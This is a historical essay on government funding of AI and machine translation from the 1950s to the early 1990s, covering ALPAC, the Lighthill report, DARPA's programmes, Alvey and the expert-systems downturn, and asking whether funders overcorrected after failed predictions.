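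The program had six rules and a dictionary of 250 Russian stems and endings. Code numbers in the dictionary determined which rule the computer applied. For example, the Russian for "major general" is *gyeneral mayor*, with the words reversed. The entry for *mayor* had the code 110, which made the computer check whether the previous word had the code 21. *Gyeneral* did, so the computer swapped the two words. Under other rules, the computer chose between two English meanings by checking a neighbouring word or ending. No Russian word had more than two translations, and the sentences included no questions, negatives or subordinate clauses.

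*Electronic Translation* (1954), a report in the Journal of the Franklin Institute, quotes Léon Dostert, the Georgetown linguist behind the project, predicting that "five, perhaps three years hence" electronic translation might well be an accomplished fact in important areas of several languages. He admitted that nobody could yet put in a Russian book and get out an English one, and he thought that scientific and technical writing might need as many as a hundred rules.

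The forecast set 1959 as the latest date, and it failed. The Georgetown researchers abandoned the 1954 method within months of starting a full-scale project in 1956. When they tried to produce useful translations in 1962, people had to correct the output, and the whole process took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary translation. Other research groups had dismissed the demonstration from the start.

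The government funded the research anyway, partly because Soviet scientists had their own translation program ready to demonstrate by early 1956. In 1964, with progress slow, the funding agencies had the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) reported $19.8 million in federal support for machine translation research: $11.9 million from the Defense Department, $6.6 million from the National Science Foundation and $1.3 million from the CIA. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, puts the true figure nearer $12–13 million, because the total includes unrelated linguistic research and, probably, much Air Force spending on computer equipment.

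### What the committee measured

John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories chaired the committee. Two of its members had worked on machine translation and lost faith in it. The committee decided that most of the research had a practical aim, so it asked whether the machines saved money, improved translation or met a need that people could not.

ALPAC found no shortage of translators. The Joint Publications Research Service, a government translation office, had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in a typical month. About 500 translators were looking for work through the federal employment office in Washington, which had no requests for full-time translators. The committee had not met any intelligence organisation that wanted more money for human translation.

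The psychologist John Carroll measured the quality of six translations of passages from a Russian book, three by people and three by machines. Eighteen Harvard students who knew no Russian rated sentences for intelligibility on a scale from 1 to 9. The human translations averaged between 7.4 and 8.3, and the machine translations between 4.7 and 5.7. A score of 5 meant that a reader could get the general idea "only after considerable study". In a separate study, people who read raw machine translations of physics texts were 21% slower and understood 29% less than people who read human translations.

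Correcting the machine's output, known as post-editing, removed most of the savings. In a trial with 23 translators, the average speed was 8.7 words a minute for both post-editing and translating from scratch. The four fastest translators produced 34% less when post-editing, while the four slowest produced 37% more. Hutchins complains that the committee stressed the bad news from this trial, although equal numbers of translators found post-editing easier and harder than ordinary translation.

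The committee then estimated what an agency would pay for 11 million Russian words a year by each method.

| Method | Quality, as ALPAC rated it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Raw machine output | Unsatisfactory | $80,000 or more |
| Joint Publications Research Service | Fair | $240,000 |
| Human translators with computer-made glossaries | Excellent | $310,000 |
| Outside contractors | Fair to good | $350,000 |
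| Post-edited machine output | Fair | $400,000 |
| Staff translators | Good | $440,000 |

Raw output was by far the cheapest, so the committee had to show that it cost readers more than it saved. For every 1,000 Russian words, it put the saving at

S = C_H − C_M − WN(T_M − T_H)

Here C_H and C_M are the costs of human and machine translation, W is the hourly cost of a reader's time, N is the number of readers, and T_H and T_M are the hours each reader spends on the human and machine versions. For 1,000 words, the committee used translation costs of $21.60 and $7.63, reading times of 0.08 and 0.16 hours, and $10 an hour for readers. The saving from machine translation is $13.97 minus 80 cents per reader, which becomes a loss at the eighteenth reader. One agency sent about 90% of its translations to 175 people. With 175 readers, raw machine output would cost about $126 more per 1,000 words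 than human translation.

This is the weakest part of ALPAC's case, because it assumes that everyone who received a translation read all of it. If 175 people received a paper and only five read it, machine translation was cheaper. The committee accepted that raw machine output could save money on documents with few readers, but thought there were too few such documents to justify a computer centre.

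The committee also printed recent output from four systems beside sentences from the 1954 demonstration, and remarked that the older sentences were more readable. Hutchins rightly objects that the 1954 program was built to translate those sentences, whereas the later systems translated text that nobody had prepared for them. The cost and quality figures do not depend on this comparison.

### What it recommended

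ALPAC concluded that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation", meaning translation of general scientific text without human help. It did not call the goal impossible. It quoted Victor Yngve of MIT, who was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be practical but said that it required basic knowledge nobody yet had, and that people could only guess how long it would take to acquire. Given that uncertainty, the committee was right to limit its doubts to the near future.

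The report still supported research. It recommended that agencies fund practical improvements to translation, including computer aids for translators. In a West German military test, translators without computer-made glossaries had taken 66% longer on average than those with them. The report also recommended supporting computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, as a science, whether or not it helped translators. Pierce later suggested $2.5 to $3 million a year for this, spread over four or five research centres. The Academy's science policy committee had asked him for that figure because it feared that the report would lead agencies to cut computational linguistics as well.

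### What the agencies cut

Slocum (1985), in *Machine Translation*, writes that agencies followed ALPAC's recommendations, except that they reduced spending on long-term research in computational linguistics instead of increasing it. In 1960 about a dozen American groups had federal funding for machine translation. By 1973 only three projects had it, and by late 1975 none did, although the University of Texas received federal support again from 1977 to 1980.

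The report was not the only cause. Hutchins notes that projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan had ended in 1962 and Harvard's in 1964, and that Georgetown had received no funding after 1963. Other projects continued for years after the report, Wayne State University's until 1972 and Texas's until 1975. The Air Force even funded a study by Lehmann and Stachowitz (1971), *Feasibility Study on Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, on whether the original goal was still attainable.

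Still, the evidence that the report contributed to the cuts goes beyond their timing. The agencies had commissioned the inquiry to decide what to fund, and its report gave them reasons to cut. *The Nebulous future of machine translation*, a notice in Communications of the ACM, described research administrators in government as disturbed by the report and attributed the field's uncertain future to the bad publicity. Hutchins recalls that for years afterwards an interest in machine translation was "something to keep quiet about".

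The overcorrection came mostly from how people used the report. The committee made a narrow, well-supported judgement about the near future. Many scientists and officials took it to mean that machine translation was hopeless, and agencies cut the basic research that the committee had told them to protect. These cuts fell mainly on machine translation and the field closest to it, while the British cuts of the 1970s affected AI research generally.

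### Where the work continued

American agencies kept using machine translation after the report. Slocum explains that they had no other quick way to gather information from Russian sources. In *The Future of MT* (1976), Troike, the director of the Center for Applied Linguistics, reported that programs at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and Wright-Patterson Air Force Base were producing thousands of usable translations a year. Scientists at Oak Ridge and at Euratom, the European nuclear agency, had chosen machine translation over human translation when offered both.

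The ALPAC report printed clumsy output from four systems. One was probably a forerunner of SYSTRAN, developed by Peter Toma, who had left the Georgetown project in 1962. The Air Force adopted SYSTRAN in 1970 to translate Russian. The European Commission bought an English–French version in 1976, and its translators corrected the output when needed.

In Canada, a group at the University of Montreal built TAUM-METEO, which began translating public weather forecasts from English into French in 1977. Forecasts use a small vocabulary and repeat the same patterns, and the system passed sentences it could not handle to human translators. The group next worked on translating aircraft maintenance manuals, which proved much harder, and the Canadian government ended that project in 1981. Soviet researchers continued through the 1970s and built an English–Russian system in Moscow. Japan's government began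 a large project at Kyoto University in 1982, and Japanese electronics companies sold their own systems. By 1985, according to Slocum, Japan and European governments were subsidising the field heavily while the US government spent nothing.

A bilingual country and a multilingual Commission had far more to translate than American agencies did, so a modest system was worth more to them, whether or not they had more faith in the technology. ALPAC wrote that it might have taken a different attitude if there had been a pressing need. Hutchins mainly criticizes ALPAC for considering only the government's need for Russian documents and ignoring companies that would soon have to sell their products in many languages.

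ALPAC also judged machine output mainly as a substitute for human translation, a standard researchers had encouraged. *History and Present State of Machine Translation* describes a field that aimed to equal human translators and gave almost no serious thought to uses for imperfect output. Church and Hovy (1991), in *Good Applications for Crummy Machine Translation*, later found that the success of an evaluation often depended on choosing a suitable application. For example, a scientist deciding whether a Russian paper is worth translating properly can tolerate text too poor to publish.

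### Did the cuts delay machine translation?

Hutchins believes that the cuts damaged American research on other languages for two decades while Europe and Japan moved ahead. Troike, though an advocate of new funding, called the cut "timely" because the existing programs had largely exhausted what computers and linguistics then had to offer. But Troike complained that by 1976 both had advanced and nobody was paying to try again. A group at Berkeley, one of the few that had tried, had lost its funding the year before. On this view, the agencies' mistake was leaving a sensible decision in place for too long.

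Countries that kept funding machine translation provide a rough test of how much the American cuts mattered. If the cuts set the field back twenty years, researchers elsewhere should have had good general translation by the 1980s. They had useful products for narrow or post-edited work, but none could reliably translate ordinary text without help. The European Community's large research programme, Eurotra, ran through the 1980s and never delivered a working system. Most of these projects relied on rules and dictionaries that experts wrote by hand, and more money for that approach would probably have brought better products of the same kind.

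The advance came from a statistical approach, which the mathematician Warren Weaver had suggested in 1949, according to *Machine translation over fifty years* (Hutchins, 2001). In the late 1980s a group at IBM took it up, using methods from speech recognition. Their program used the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in English and French. It estimated the probability that one word was a translation of another from how often the two appeared in matching sentences. In a 1990 test with an English vocabulary of only 1,000 words, it produced acceptable translations of 48% of 73 sentences. By 1993 the group was using about 1.8 million sentence pairs.

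Anyone attempting this in 1966 would have found computing power a bigger obstacle than the text. IBM's collection contained roughly 60 million words in the two languages. The Air Force's machine translation centre paid about $4.10 to type 1,000 words into a computer, so entering the whole collection would have cost about $250,000, a small fraction of what agencies had already spent. But IBM's 1993 vocabularies of 42,000 English and 58,000 French words allow 2.4 billion possible pairs. Even after discarding the pairs that never occurred together, the program had to store and repeatedly update millions of probabilities. A large scientific computer of 1966 could hold about 32,000 numbers in its main memory.

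Neural translation, in which a network learns to turn whole sentences into another language, needed far more data and computing power. Researchers tried small versions in the 1990s, but the method overtook statistical systems only in the mid-2010s, when it was trained on tens of millions of sentence pairs using large numbers of graphics processors. The decisions of the 1960s can have had little effect on when this happened.

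A research programme on the scale Pierce proposed might have kept people collecting text and testing ideas, so that they tried statistical methods as soon as computers were powerful enough. Since IBM's machines still had trouble handling small vocabularies in 1990, statistical translation would probably have arrived only a few years earlier, not decades. The agencies that made the cuts lost less than the field did. They still had plenty of human translators and could buy better software when it appeared, as the Air Force did four years after the ALPAC report.

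## The Lighthill report and AI funding in the 1970s

In 1973 Britain's Science Research Council (SRC), which funded most university science, published an assessment of AI by James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for work on fluid flow and aircraft noise. It covered the whole field, whereas the ALPAC committee had judged a single application. Popular histories treat the Lighthill report as the start of a "first AI winter", from 1974 to 1980, in which British support collapsed and American funders lost faith too.

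### Why the council wanted a report

The Science Research Council published the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) with several replies. Lighthill explained that the council was receiving more and more applications for AI research and that its chairman wanted an opinion from outside the field. He offered only a lay person's view, based on two months of reading and conversation.

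Jim Howe, who later ran the AI department at Edinburgh, the main British centre, gives another reason in *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University* (2007). The Edinburgh group's founders had quarrelled. Donald Michie wanted to design intelligent robots, while Richard Gregory and Christopher Longuet-Higgins wanted to use computers to model the mind. Gregory left in 1970 and the university reorganised the group, but the quarrels continued. The SRC, which funded much of the work, heard about them. Edinburgh was also pressing for a PDP-10, the American computer used by most US AI laboratories.

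Agar's *What is science for?* (2020), which draws on Lighthill's papers, shows that the SRC gave Lighthill a preliminary steer on a report that was supposed to be independent. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) calls it "quite a strong steer". In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM, 2023), the historian Thomas Haigh writes that the SRC commissioned the report specifically to justify cutting funding to Michie's laboratory. If Haigh is right, the failed predictions gave the council an argument for a cut it already wanted, and the case is a poor example of overcorrection.

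But Lighthill probably didn't need much steering. Agar finds that Lighthill believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems, and much AI research did not.

### Three categories and an explosion

Lighthill divided the field into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, such as machines that read print or assemble products. Category C was the use of computers to study the brain and nervous system. Between them lay category B, "building robots", which in practice included any program that imitated a human ability without being useful or explaining the brain. Chess programs and robots that stacked coloured blocks both belonged there. Lighthill thought that B was worth funding only if it helped A or C. (Michie had drawn the field in much the same way in a 1965 report for the SRC, as two large areas joined by a bridge with a question mark on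 it. Agar concludes that Lighthill must have taken the picture, directly or indirectly, from the man it was used against.)

Lighthill judged that categories A and C had achieved something, though less than researchers had hoped, and that B had largely failed. His evidence included failed predictions. Scientists had written to him in 1972 that an all-purpose machine intelligence was possible in the 1980s and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. Lighthill thought it wise to compare such claims with the results of earlier predictions.

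His main technical argument was the combinatorial explosion. If a program has n choices at each step and must plan r steps ahead, the number of possible paths is

n^r

Suppose a robot can examine 1,000 paths a second.

| Choices at each step | Steps | Paths | Time to examine them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 100,000 | 100 seconds |
| 10 | 10 | 10 billion | 116 days |
| 3 | 10 | 59,049 | 59 seconds |
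| 3 | 20 | 3.5 billion | 40 days |

Faster machines alone would not solve the problem. A computer a thousand times faster would finish the 116-day search in under three hours, but would need 116 days again once the plan grew from ten steps to thirteen. The third row shows the effect of a heuristic, a rule of thumb for which choices the program can ignore. Heuristics worked, but Lighthill pointed out that people supplied them, one subject at a time. The programs he admired, such as DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements, contained a lot of human knowledge about one narrow subject, and he saw no sign of a general method.

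### The replies

Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, answered in the same volume that Lighthill's category B should stand for basic research. He argued that its aim was to find out what mechanisms could produce intelligent behaviour, whether or not brains used them, and that most of the new ideas and programming languages in the other two categories had come from it. He also thought the wild forecasts were irrelevant to the merit of what researchers had achieved. He was right about past work, but the SRC was deciding whether to fund future work, and the forecasters' record was relevant to that decision.

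Sutherland gave British AI only qualified support. He thought the country had little first-class basic research, that much of its work was about seven years behind the leading American laboratories, and that spending a large sum at once, such as £1 million, would be a waste. He wanted a PDP-10 computer and generous support for a few able people. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, broadly agreed with Lighthill, but warned that it would be disastrous to conclude that AI as a whole was bad and should get no funding. Even Longuet-Higgins, from Edinburgh, praised most of the report.

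Michie complained that Lighthill had read the work of leading American researchers without asking for their views, although the American effort was at least twenty times the size of Britain's. He argued that robots were equipment for testing theories of intelligence, as wind tunnels are for theories of flight, and that nobody would describe aerodynamics as "building wind tunnels".

John McCarthy of Stanford, one of the field's founders, made a similar point in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* (1974). He argued that Lighthill's categories left out AI's main scientific aim, the study of problem solving itself, independent of applications and of brains. He added that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning and used heuristics to deal with it. This is a fair correction of Lighthill's history, but researchers had not overcome the problem. As Sutherland admitted,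 nobody could yet make a program create its own heuristics.

McCarthy conceded more than Michie. He wrote that inventors of supposedly general methods had published predictions with specific dates that turned out to be wrong, and he wished they would express their hopes more carefully. He also mentioned his £250 bet that a program would play chess better than an experienced amateur by 1978. He lost the bet that year, when the Scottish master David Levy beat the best program available.

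The BBC televised a debate in 1973 in which Lighthill faced Michie, McCarthy and Gregory and called the general-purpose robot a mirage.

### What researchers expected

Michie had better evidence about expectations than Lighthill's letters. He conducted the 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists on human-level machines and published the results in *Nature* the following February. About half of those who answered a question about the risk of intelligent machines taking over human affairs called it negligible.

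Lighthill and the researchers in Michie's poll disagreed less about dates than the quarrel suggests. Lighthill reported that people who had studied the work generally thought broad, self-organising systems were unrealistic in the twentieth century, and nearly three-quarters of Michie's respondents put human-level machines beyond 1992. Lighthill made the field look more extravagant than it was by quoting scientists who had written to him about the 1980s and were more optimistic than most of their colleagues. The dispute was mainly about whether work that might take fifty years deserved immediate public funding.

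Michie ran the poll once, before the report came out, so it provides a baseline but cannot show whether anyone lost confidence afterwards. It also covered researchers, not the officials who funded them.

Lighthill declined to make predictions beyond 2000, and on general intelligence he was right up to that date. He did worse on particular tasks. He wrote that machine recognition of handwriting appeared "completely out of reach", but by the late 1990s American banks were using neural networks to read the amounts on millions of cheques a day. Two years after the US Air Force adopted SYSTRAN, he said that nothing since 1966 had shaken ALPAC's verdict on machine translation. He found the results of chess programs discouraging, but one beat the world champion in 1997. These systems were narrow, which was consistent with his argument, but several arrived within the 25 years his report covered.

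### Who lost support in Britain

Historians know much more about how the SRC commissioned the report than about what it then spent on AI. Lighthill made no costed recommendations, and the SRC removed his comments on particular British groups before publication. Because there is no reliable record of grants over time, the best guide to the spending is what happened to people and projects.

Edinburgh's robotics research lost the most. In 1974 the university gave Michie a separate research unit and put the other groups into a single Department of Artificial Intelligence. Longuet-Higgins left for Sussex. *A Short History of the Early Years of Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh* (Williams, Galanos and Yang, 2024) describes the following years as lean and reports that the department had only four academic staff by 1979.

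That number overstates the damage to British research. Howe notes that two leading theorists, Rod Burstall and Gordon Plotkin, left the AI staff but moved to Edinburgh's computer science department in the same year. The Lighthill report was also not the only cause of the AI department's troubles. The reorganisation of 1974 followed the university's own inquiry into the quarrels, and inflation and government cuts were squeezing every British university in the mid-1970s.

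Other work continued, including Edinburgh's research on automated reasoning, although Lighthill had listed theorem proving among the disappointments. One result was David Warren's version of Prolog, a logic programming language. By 1977, Warren and his colleagues had a compiler running on the DECsystem-10, the renamed PDP-10. Essex already had a PDP-10 in early 1974, according to *AI at Essex University* (1974). In *Edinburgh AI Dept*, Bundy (1983) describes a department that had steadily expanded its teaching since 1974.

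Neural networks, the basis of today's AI, fell mostly into category C, which Lighthill wanted to keep. He saw value in studying which kinds of network could recall and classify things, though mainly for what they might reveal about the brain. Longuet-Higgins continued to supervise Geoffrey Hinton, who completed an Edinburgh doctorate in 1977 and later became a leader in the revival of neural networks.

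Howe nonetheless remembers a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics, which lasted a decade and affected the United States to a lesser extent. Lighthill had rejected only one of his three categories, but, as with ALPAC, readers seem to have applied a limited criticism to all related work. Howe's recollection is the best evidence of overcorrection in the British case, though he lived through the period on the losing side and is more precise about the loss of confidence than about funding.

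### ARPA's own reasons

The US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) reportedly spent more on AI in the 1960s than the rest of the world combined. Most of the money went to MIT and Stanford, and Carnegie Mellon later received substantial funding too. Haigh writes that ARPA funded well-connected groups without competitive review or asking them to deliver anything specific.

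Congress began to end this arrangement before Lighthill wrote his report. During the Vietnam War, critics worried about military influence over universities. In 1969 Senator Mike Mansfield secured an amendment that barred the Defense Department from funding research without a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function. Congress softened the wording a year later, but officials had learned to ask what a project was for. ARPA added "Defense" to its name in 1972 and became DARPA. Haigh dates both the restriction and the new name to 1973, which makes them look closer to the Lighthill report than they were. The amendment applied to all research, so it isn't evidence that anyone had lost faith in AI. From 1975 a new director, George Heilmeier, pressed the AI laboratories harder to show military uses.

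ARPA's speech understanding programme is a better test of the overcorrection claim because it had written goals and a deadline. It began in 1971 as a five-year effort, costing about $3 million a year, to build systems that could understand connected speech. A committee led by Allen Newell of Carnegie Mellon set the goals, which were to handle a vocabulary of about 1,000 words and several cooperative speakers while misunderstanding fewer than 10% of sentences. Lighthill wrote in 1972 that large sums spent on recognising ordinary speech had been "wholly wasted".

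In 1976 Carnegie Mellon's Harpy system met the goals. With a vocabulary of 1,011 words, it misunderstood about 5% of sentences from five speakers. A system from the company BBN understood only 44% of its test sentences, and one from the System Development Corporation understood 24%, though both attempted less restricted language. Harpy succeeded partly because its grammar allowed only a limited set of sentences. It also took dozens of times longer to process a sentence than a person took to speak it. DARPA declined to fund a second five years and did not run another large speech programme until the mid-1980s.

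DARPA's speech programme ran its full term, although some popular accounts say the agency cancelled it in anger in 1974. The prediction did not fail either, at least as the committee had written it, so this case lacks the failed prediction that would start an overcorrection. DARPA could reasonably have judged that such a slow and restricted system had no military use yet, but it stopped funding the work just after one team had shown which approach worked. That team's system, Harpy, searched a single network of all permitted pronunciations and sentences, an idea close to the statistical methods that came to dominate speech recognition in the 1980s. IBM and others kept working on those methods in the meantime, so DARPA's withdrawal hurt the field less than it might appear.

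### Did interest in AI fall?

Haigh doubts that there was a general AI winter. His main evidence is the membership of SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the American professional society for computing. SIGART's membership roughly doubled between 1969 and 1973, to 1,241, and reached 3,500 by mid-1978, when the winter was supposedly at its worst. It grew by about 23% a year after the Lighthill report, compared with about 19% a year before it. The ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978, so the society's growth cannot fully explain SIGART's.

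Haigh adds that the phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common in English-language books through the 1970s. This is weaker evidence, because books attacking AI use the phrase too. The spread of teaching is more persuasive. In the lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence*, Haigh counts seven AI textbooks published between 1971 and 1977, and nearly 1,000 people registered for the field's international conference in 1977.

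However, membership figures cannot show how funding changed. An individual could join SIGART for a small fee, while a robotics laboratory needed a large grant every year. If funding had stayed level from 1973 to 1978 while membership grew 2.8 times, the money per member would have fallen by about 65%, and many researchers would have faced a severe shortage. A student who joined to receive the newsletter also counted as much as the head of a laboratory. SIGART was mainly American, so its membership is weak evidence about Britain.

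Haigh's figures are strong evidence that interest did not fall in the United States. He accepts that the elite laboratories may have lost out when DARPA attached more conditions to its funding. He suggests that their experience dominates the story because their members gave the keynotes and wrote the memoirs. This explanation fits what is known, but testing it would require grant totals for the smaller universities. Haigh calls the membership count a first step.

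### The Alvey programme

In April 1983 the British government announced the Alvey programme, a five-year, £350 million plan for research in advanced computing. The government was to pay £200 million and industry the rest. AI, under the name "intelligent knowledge-based systems", was one of the programme's main areas, along with microchips, software engineering and better ways for people to use computers. Most of the money was for the other areas, but AI's share was still far more than British AI researchers had received in the 1970s. Edinburgh's AI department grew from 4 academic staff to 15.

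The immediate cause of the Alvey programme was British alarm at Japan's Fifth Generation computer project. Japan presented the project to foreign visitors in October 1981, and within months the British government set up the committee that designed the programme. The Japanese planned to rely heavily on logic programming, which Edinburgh's Prolog had strongly influenced, so Britain was alarmed partly by another country's use of research that Britain had continued to fund.

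Some reassessment had begun earlier. In July 1979 an MP asked the government to encourage a fresh look at AI research, and a minister replied that the SRC had recently begun to review AI work relevant to robotics (Hansard, 1979). Howe credits the recovery of confidence largely to expert systems, programs that applied specialists' knowledge to practical tasks. By October 1982 Needham, who had agreed with Lighthill nine years before, had written a report with Peter Swinnerton-Dyer recommending a significant expansion of Edinburgh's staff and facilities.

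But Britain did not reverse Lighthill's judgement. Expert systems succeeded by storing detailed knowledge of one subject, an approach he had favoured in 1972. Agar found that when the council's chairman wrote to Lighthill about the new plans in 1982, he replied that the changes following his report had been a great help. Britain would probably have increased its support for AI in the early 1980s even without the Japanese project, but more slowly and with much less money.

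Years of little support left Edinburgh short of people. When British companies began asking for help with AI in the early 1980s, the department was too small to provide it, so in July 1983 Howe set up a separate institute to help them. The institute eventually employed about twenty technical staff and covered its costs from the start.

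## Expert systems, the Pentagon and the downturn after 1987

Expert systems, which helped restore confidence in AI in Britain, set off a much larger boom in the United States. By 1985 companies were investing about $1 billion a year in them, according to *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026). The boom collapsed after 1987. Haigh doubts that AI had a general winter in the 1970s but accepts that it had one in the late 1980s.

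### Rules and their upkeep

An expert system has two main parts. The knowledge base holds facts and if-then rules, which programmers collect by interviewing specialists. The inference engine applies them to the case at hand. MYCIN, which Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to diagnose blood infections, had rules like this one:

If the organism is Gram-negative, is rod-shaped and grows without oxygen, then there is suggestive evidence (0.6) that it is *Bacteroides*.

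The 0.6 is the specialist's confidence, on a scale where 1 means certainty. If another rule pointed to the same organism with a confidence of 0.5, MYCIN removed half of the remaining doubt:

0.6 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.8

The engine worked backwards from a possible conclusion. To test whether the organism was *Bacteroides*, it searched for rules with that conclusion, checked their conditions and prompted the doctor for any missing facts.

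Writing the rules took a long time. MYCIN's 475 rules cost twenty person-years of work, or about 24 rules per person per year, according to Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, a history of the Pentagon's AI programme of the 1980s. (DARPA commissioned the book, withdrew its funding before the end and never gave the historians full access to its records.)

The rules also went out of date. The Digital Equipment Corporation used an expert system called XCON to work out which parts each customer's computer needed, and estimated that it saved $40 million a year. But the company kept changing its products, so its staff had to change about half of XCON's several thousand rules every year. Many rules depended on the results of other rules, so changing one could cause errors in seemingly unrelated orders.

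Senator adds that expert systems gave unreliable answers near the limits of their knowledge, could not learn, and often automated only a small part of a job. For example, a program that diagnoses well saves a doctor little time, because doctors spend most of their day on other things.

### Japan's project and the American reply

In 1982, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build computers that would reason, converse and translate. One early goal was a translation system with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and 90% accuracy. By 1992, after spending roughly $400 million, the researchers had built fast computers that ran logic programs on many processors at once, but nothing close to the conversation and translation in the original plan. Ordinary computers had meanwhile become so fast and cheap that few customers wanted specialized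 ones, and the ministry gave the project's software away.

Britain answered Japan with the Alvey programme, and the United States with DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative. Between 1983 and 1993 DARPA spent an extra $1 billion on computer research, aiming to build machines that could see, hear, speak and reason. Roland and Shiman describe how DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, won support by linking the plan to President Reagan's military build-up and to fears in Congress about Japanese competition. DARPA had declined to continue its speech programme in 1976, but eight years later it was again funding speech research on a large scale, so any disappointment with the earlier work did not last.

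DARPA chose three showcase applications, one for each of the main services.

- The Pilot's Associate, for the Air Force, was to combine five expert systems that would help a pilot to plan missions, assess threats, choose tactics, watch the aircraft's condition and talk to the machine.
- Battle management software, for the Navy, was to track the readiness of ships, compare forces and simulate campaigns. Developers tested part of it at the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Pearl Harbor, using the same data that the commanders received.
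- The Autonomous Land Vehicle, for the Army, was to plan a route, recognise roads and obstacles with cameras, and drive itself.

All three applications needed expert systems far larger than any in use. Existing systems had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 of them a second, while DARPA wanted systems with 30,000 rules that could apply 12,000 a second. At the pace MYCIN's rules had been written, writing 30,000 would have taken more than 1,200 person-years. DARPA therefore paid two young companies, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, to develop general-purpose expert systems, to which a customer would only have to add knowledge of a particular subject.

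Neither company succeeded. Teknowledge delivered its product late and could not sell it commercially. IntelliCorp's researchers each worked on their own part of the problem, and the parts never fitted together. Senator points out that the main cost of an expert system was collecting its knowledge, so even with a good general-purpose system, customers would still have had most of the expense.

Computer vision also disappointed. In its first public demonstration, in 1985, the Autonomous Land Vehicle followed about a kilometre of road at roughly 3 km/h. It later reached about 20 km/h, but by 1987 DARPA had dropped the goal of achieving reconnaissance in changing surroundings by 1993. Speech recognition, however, met its original target. By the end of the programme, systems could recognise 10,000 words of continuous speech from any speaker in moderate noise. Programs for understanding written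 English exceeded their milestones.

### Why DARPA dropped expert systems

In late 1987 Jack Schwartz, a computer scientist from New York University, took over the DARPA office that ran Strategic Computing. He had recently argued in an encyclopedia article that expert systems succeeded through clever programming for narrow tasks, and that AI researchers had found no general principles that applied across tasks. On his first trip to the West Coast he met the contractors one at a time and gave each fifteen minutes or less to justify its funding. Schwartz let Teknowledge and IntelliCorp finish their current contracts with reduced funding, but told them to expect nothing more.

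These cuts come closer to fitting the overcorrection claim than anything DARPA did in the 1970s. The agency had predicted a general-purpose expert system, the prediction was failing, and the official who cut the money cited disbelief in the technology. But DARPA was already short of money in 1986, so cuts were likely anyway.

But Schwartz was right about expert systems. Frederick Hayes-Roth, who had led the work at Teknowledge, wrote in 1993 that the technology of the time had "no hope of producing a robust and general human-like intelligence". Edward Feigenbaum, their leading promoter, conceded that the first generation of expert systems had been narrow, brittle and isolated. Schwartz had also identified why the method failed, which justified sharply lowering expectations for it. Abandoning speech recognition too would have been an overcorrection, but DARPA continued to fund it into the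 late 1990s.

### What happened to the money

DARPA's AI spending did not collapse in 1987. *Developments in Artificial Intelligence*, from a National Research Council study of government support for computing, gives annual figures, shown here in millions of dollars.

| Year | DARPA, basic research | DARPA, applied research | All federal agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 21.6 | 56.0 | 105.6 |
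| 1985 | 34.1 | 78.0 | 157.1 |
| 1986 | 41.0 | 138.0 | 252.0 |
| 1987 | 44.0 | 135.5 | 257.0 |
| 1988 | 36.0 | 151.0 | 274.0 |

In 1988, the first full year after Schwartz arrived, DARPA cut funding for basic AI research by $8 million, or 18%, but raised funding for applied research by $15.5 million. Civilian agencies increased their own basic research funding by enough to offset the cut.

Spending probably fell after that. The US Department of Commerce (1994), in *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry*, estimated that the federal government spent about $150 million a year on AI research between 1989 and 1994. That is 45% less than the 1988 figure, but the two studies may have counted different things, so the true fall could have been smaller or larger. DARPA's information sciences budget, which included its basic AI research, fell from $35 million in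 1991 to $22 million in 1996.

The Commerce Department blamed the downturn on shrinking defence budgets. Officials were under pressure to show results, and they often cut long-term research first. Since the Defense Department paid for more than 80% of federal AI research, the field would have lost funding in those years even if every expert system had worked. Disappointment may have made AI easier to cut, but neither study compares AI's losses with those of other kinds of defence research, which would be needed to show this.

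Strategic Computing faded away as its managers shifted their focus from machine intelligence to "high performance computing", meaning very fast machines for problems such as weather prediction. This was a retreat from AI, although faster parallel computers were later among the things AI needed most.

### What happened to the industry

Companies that sold AI products suffered more than the researchers did. Many expert systems ran on Lisp machines, expensive computers designed to run Lisp, the main programming language of AI research. Their best-known makers were Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc. By 1987 cheaper general-purpose workstations from Sun Microsystems and others could run the same software about as well, and the market for Lisp machines collapsed. Lisp Machines Inc. went bankrupt that year and Symbolics in 1993.

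The collapse of the Lisp machine market is poor evidence that customers doubted AI, because even those who believed in expert systems had good reason to buy a Sun workstation instead. Popular histories often treat the collapse as the start of the AI winter.

Attendance at the American AI association's national conference fell from more than 5,000 in the mid-1980s to around 2,000 in the early 1990s, and the association lost more than half its members by the mid-1990s. Haigh's main evidence against a general winter in the 1970s was the growth of a similar society, so by the same measure this downturn was a general winter. Many of the people who left had probably joined for commercial reasons, and researchers had worried about the influx of such people for years. *A History of AI*, a blog, quotes the opening of a 1984 conference session called "The Dark Ages of AI", which described "deep unease"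 among experienced researchers that expectations were too high.

Firms and researchers also stopped using the name "AI". Senator recalls that during AI winters grant applicants write "machine intelligence" or "decision support" instead. Some customers preferred the term "knowledge-based systems", which did not imply that the software performed as well as an expert. Even people in the field could be reluctant to call a working product AI. Allen Newell, one of the field's founders, helped develop software for running an aircraft carrier, and when a colleague asked how much AI it contained, he said "none".

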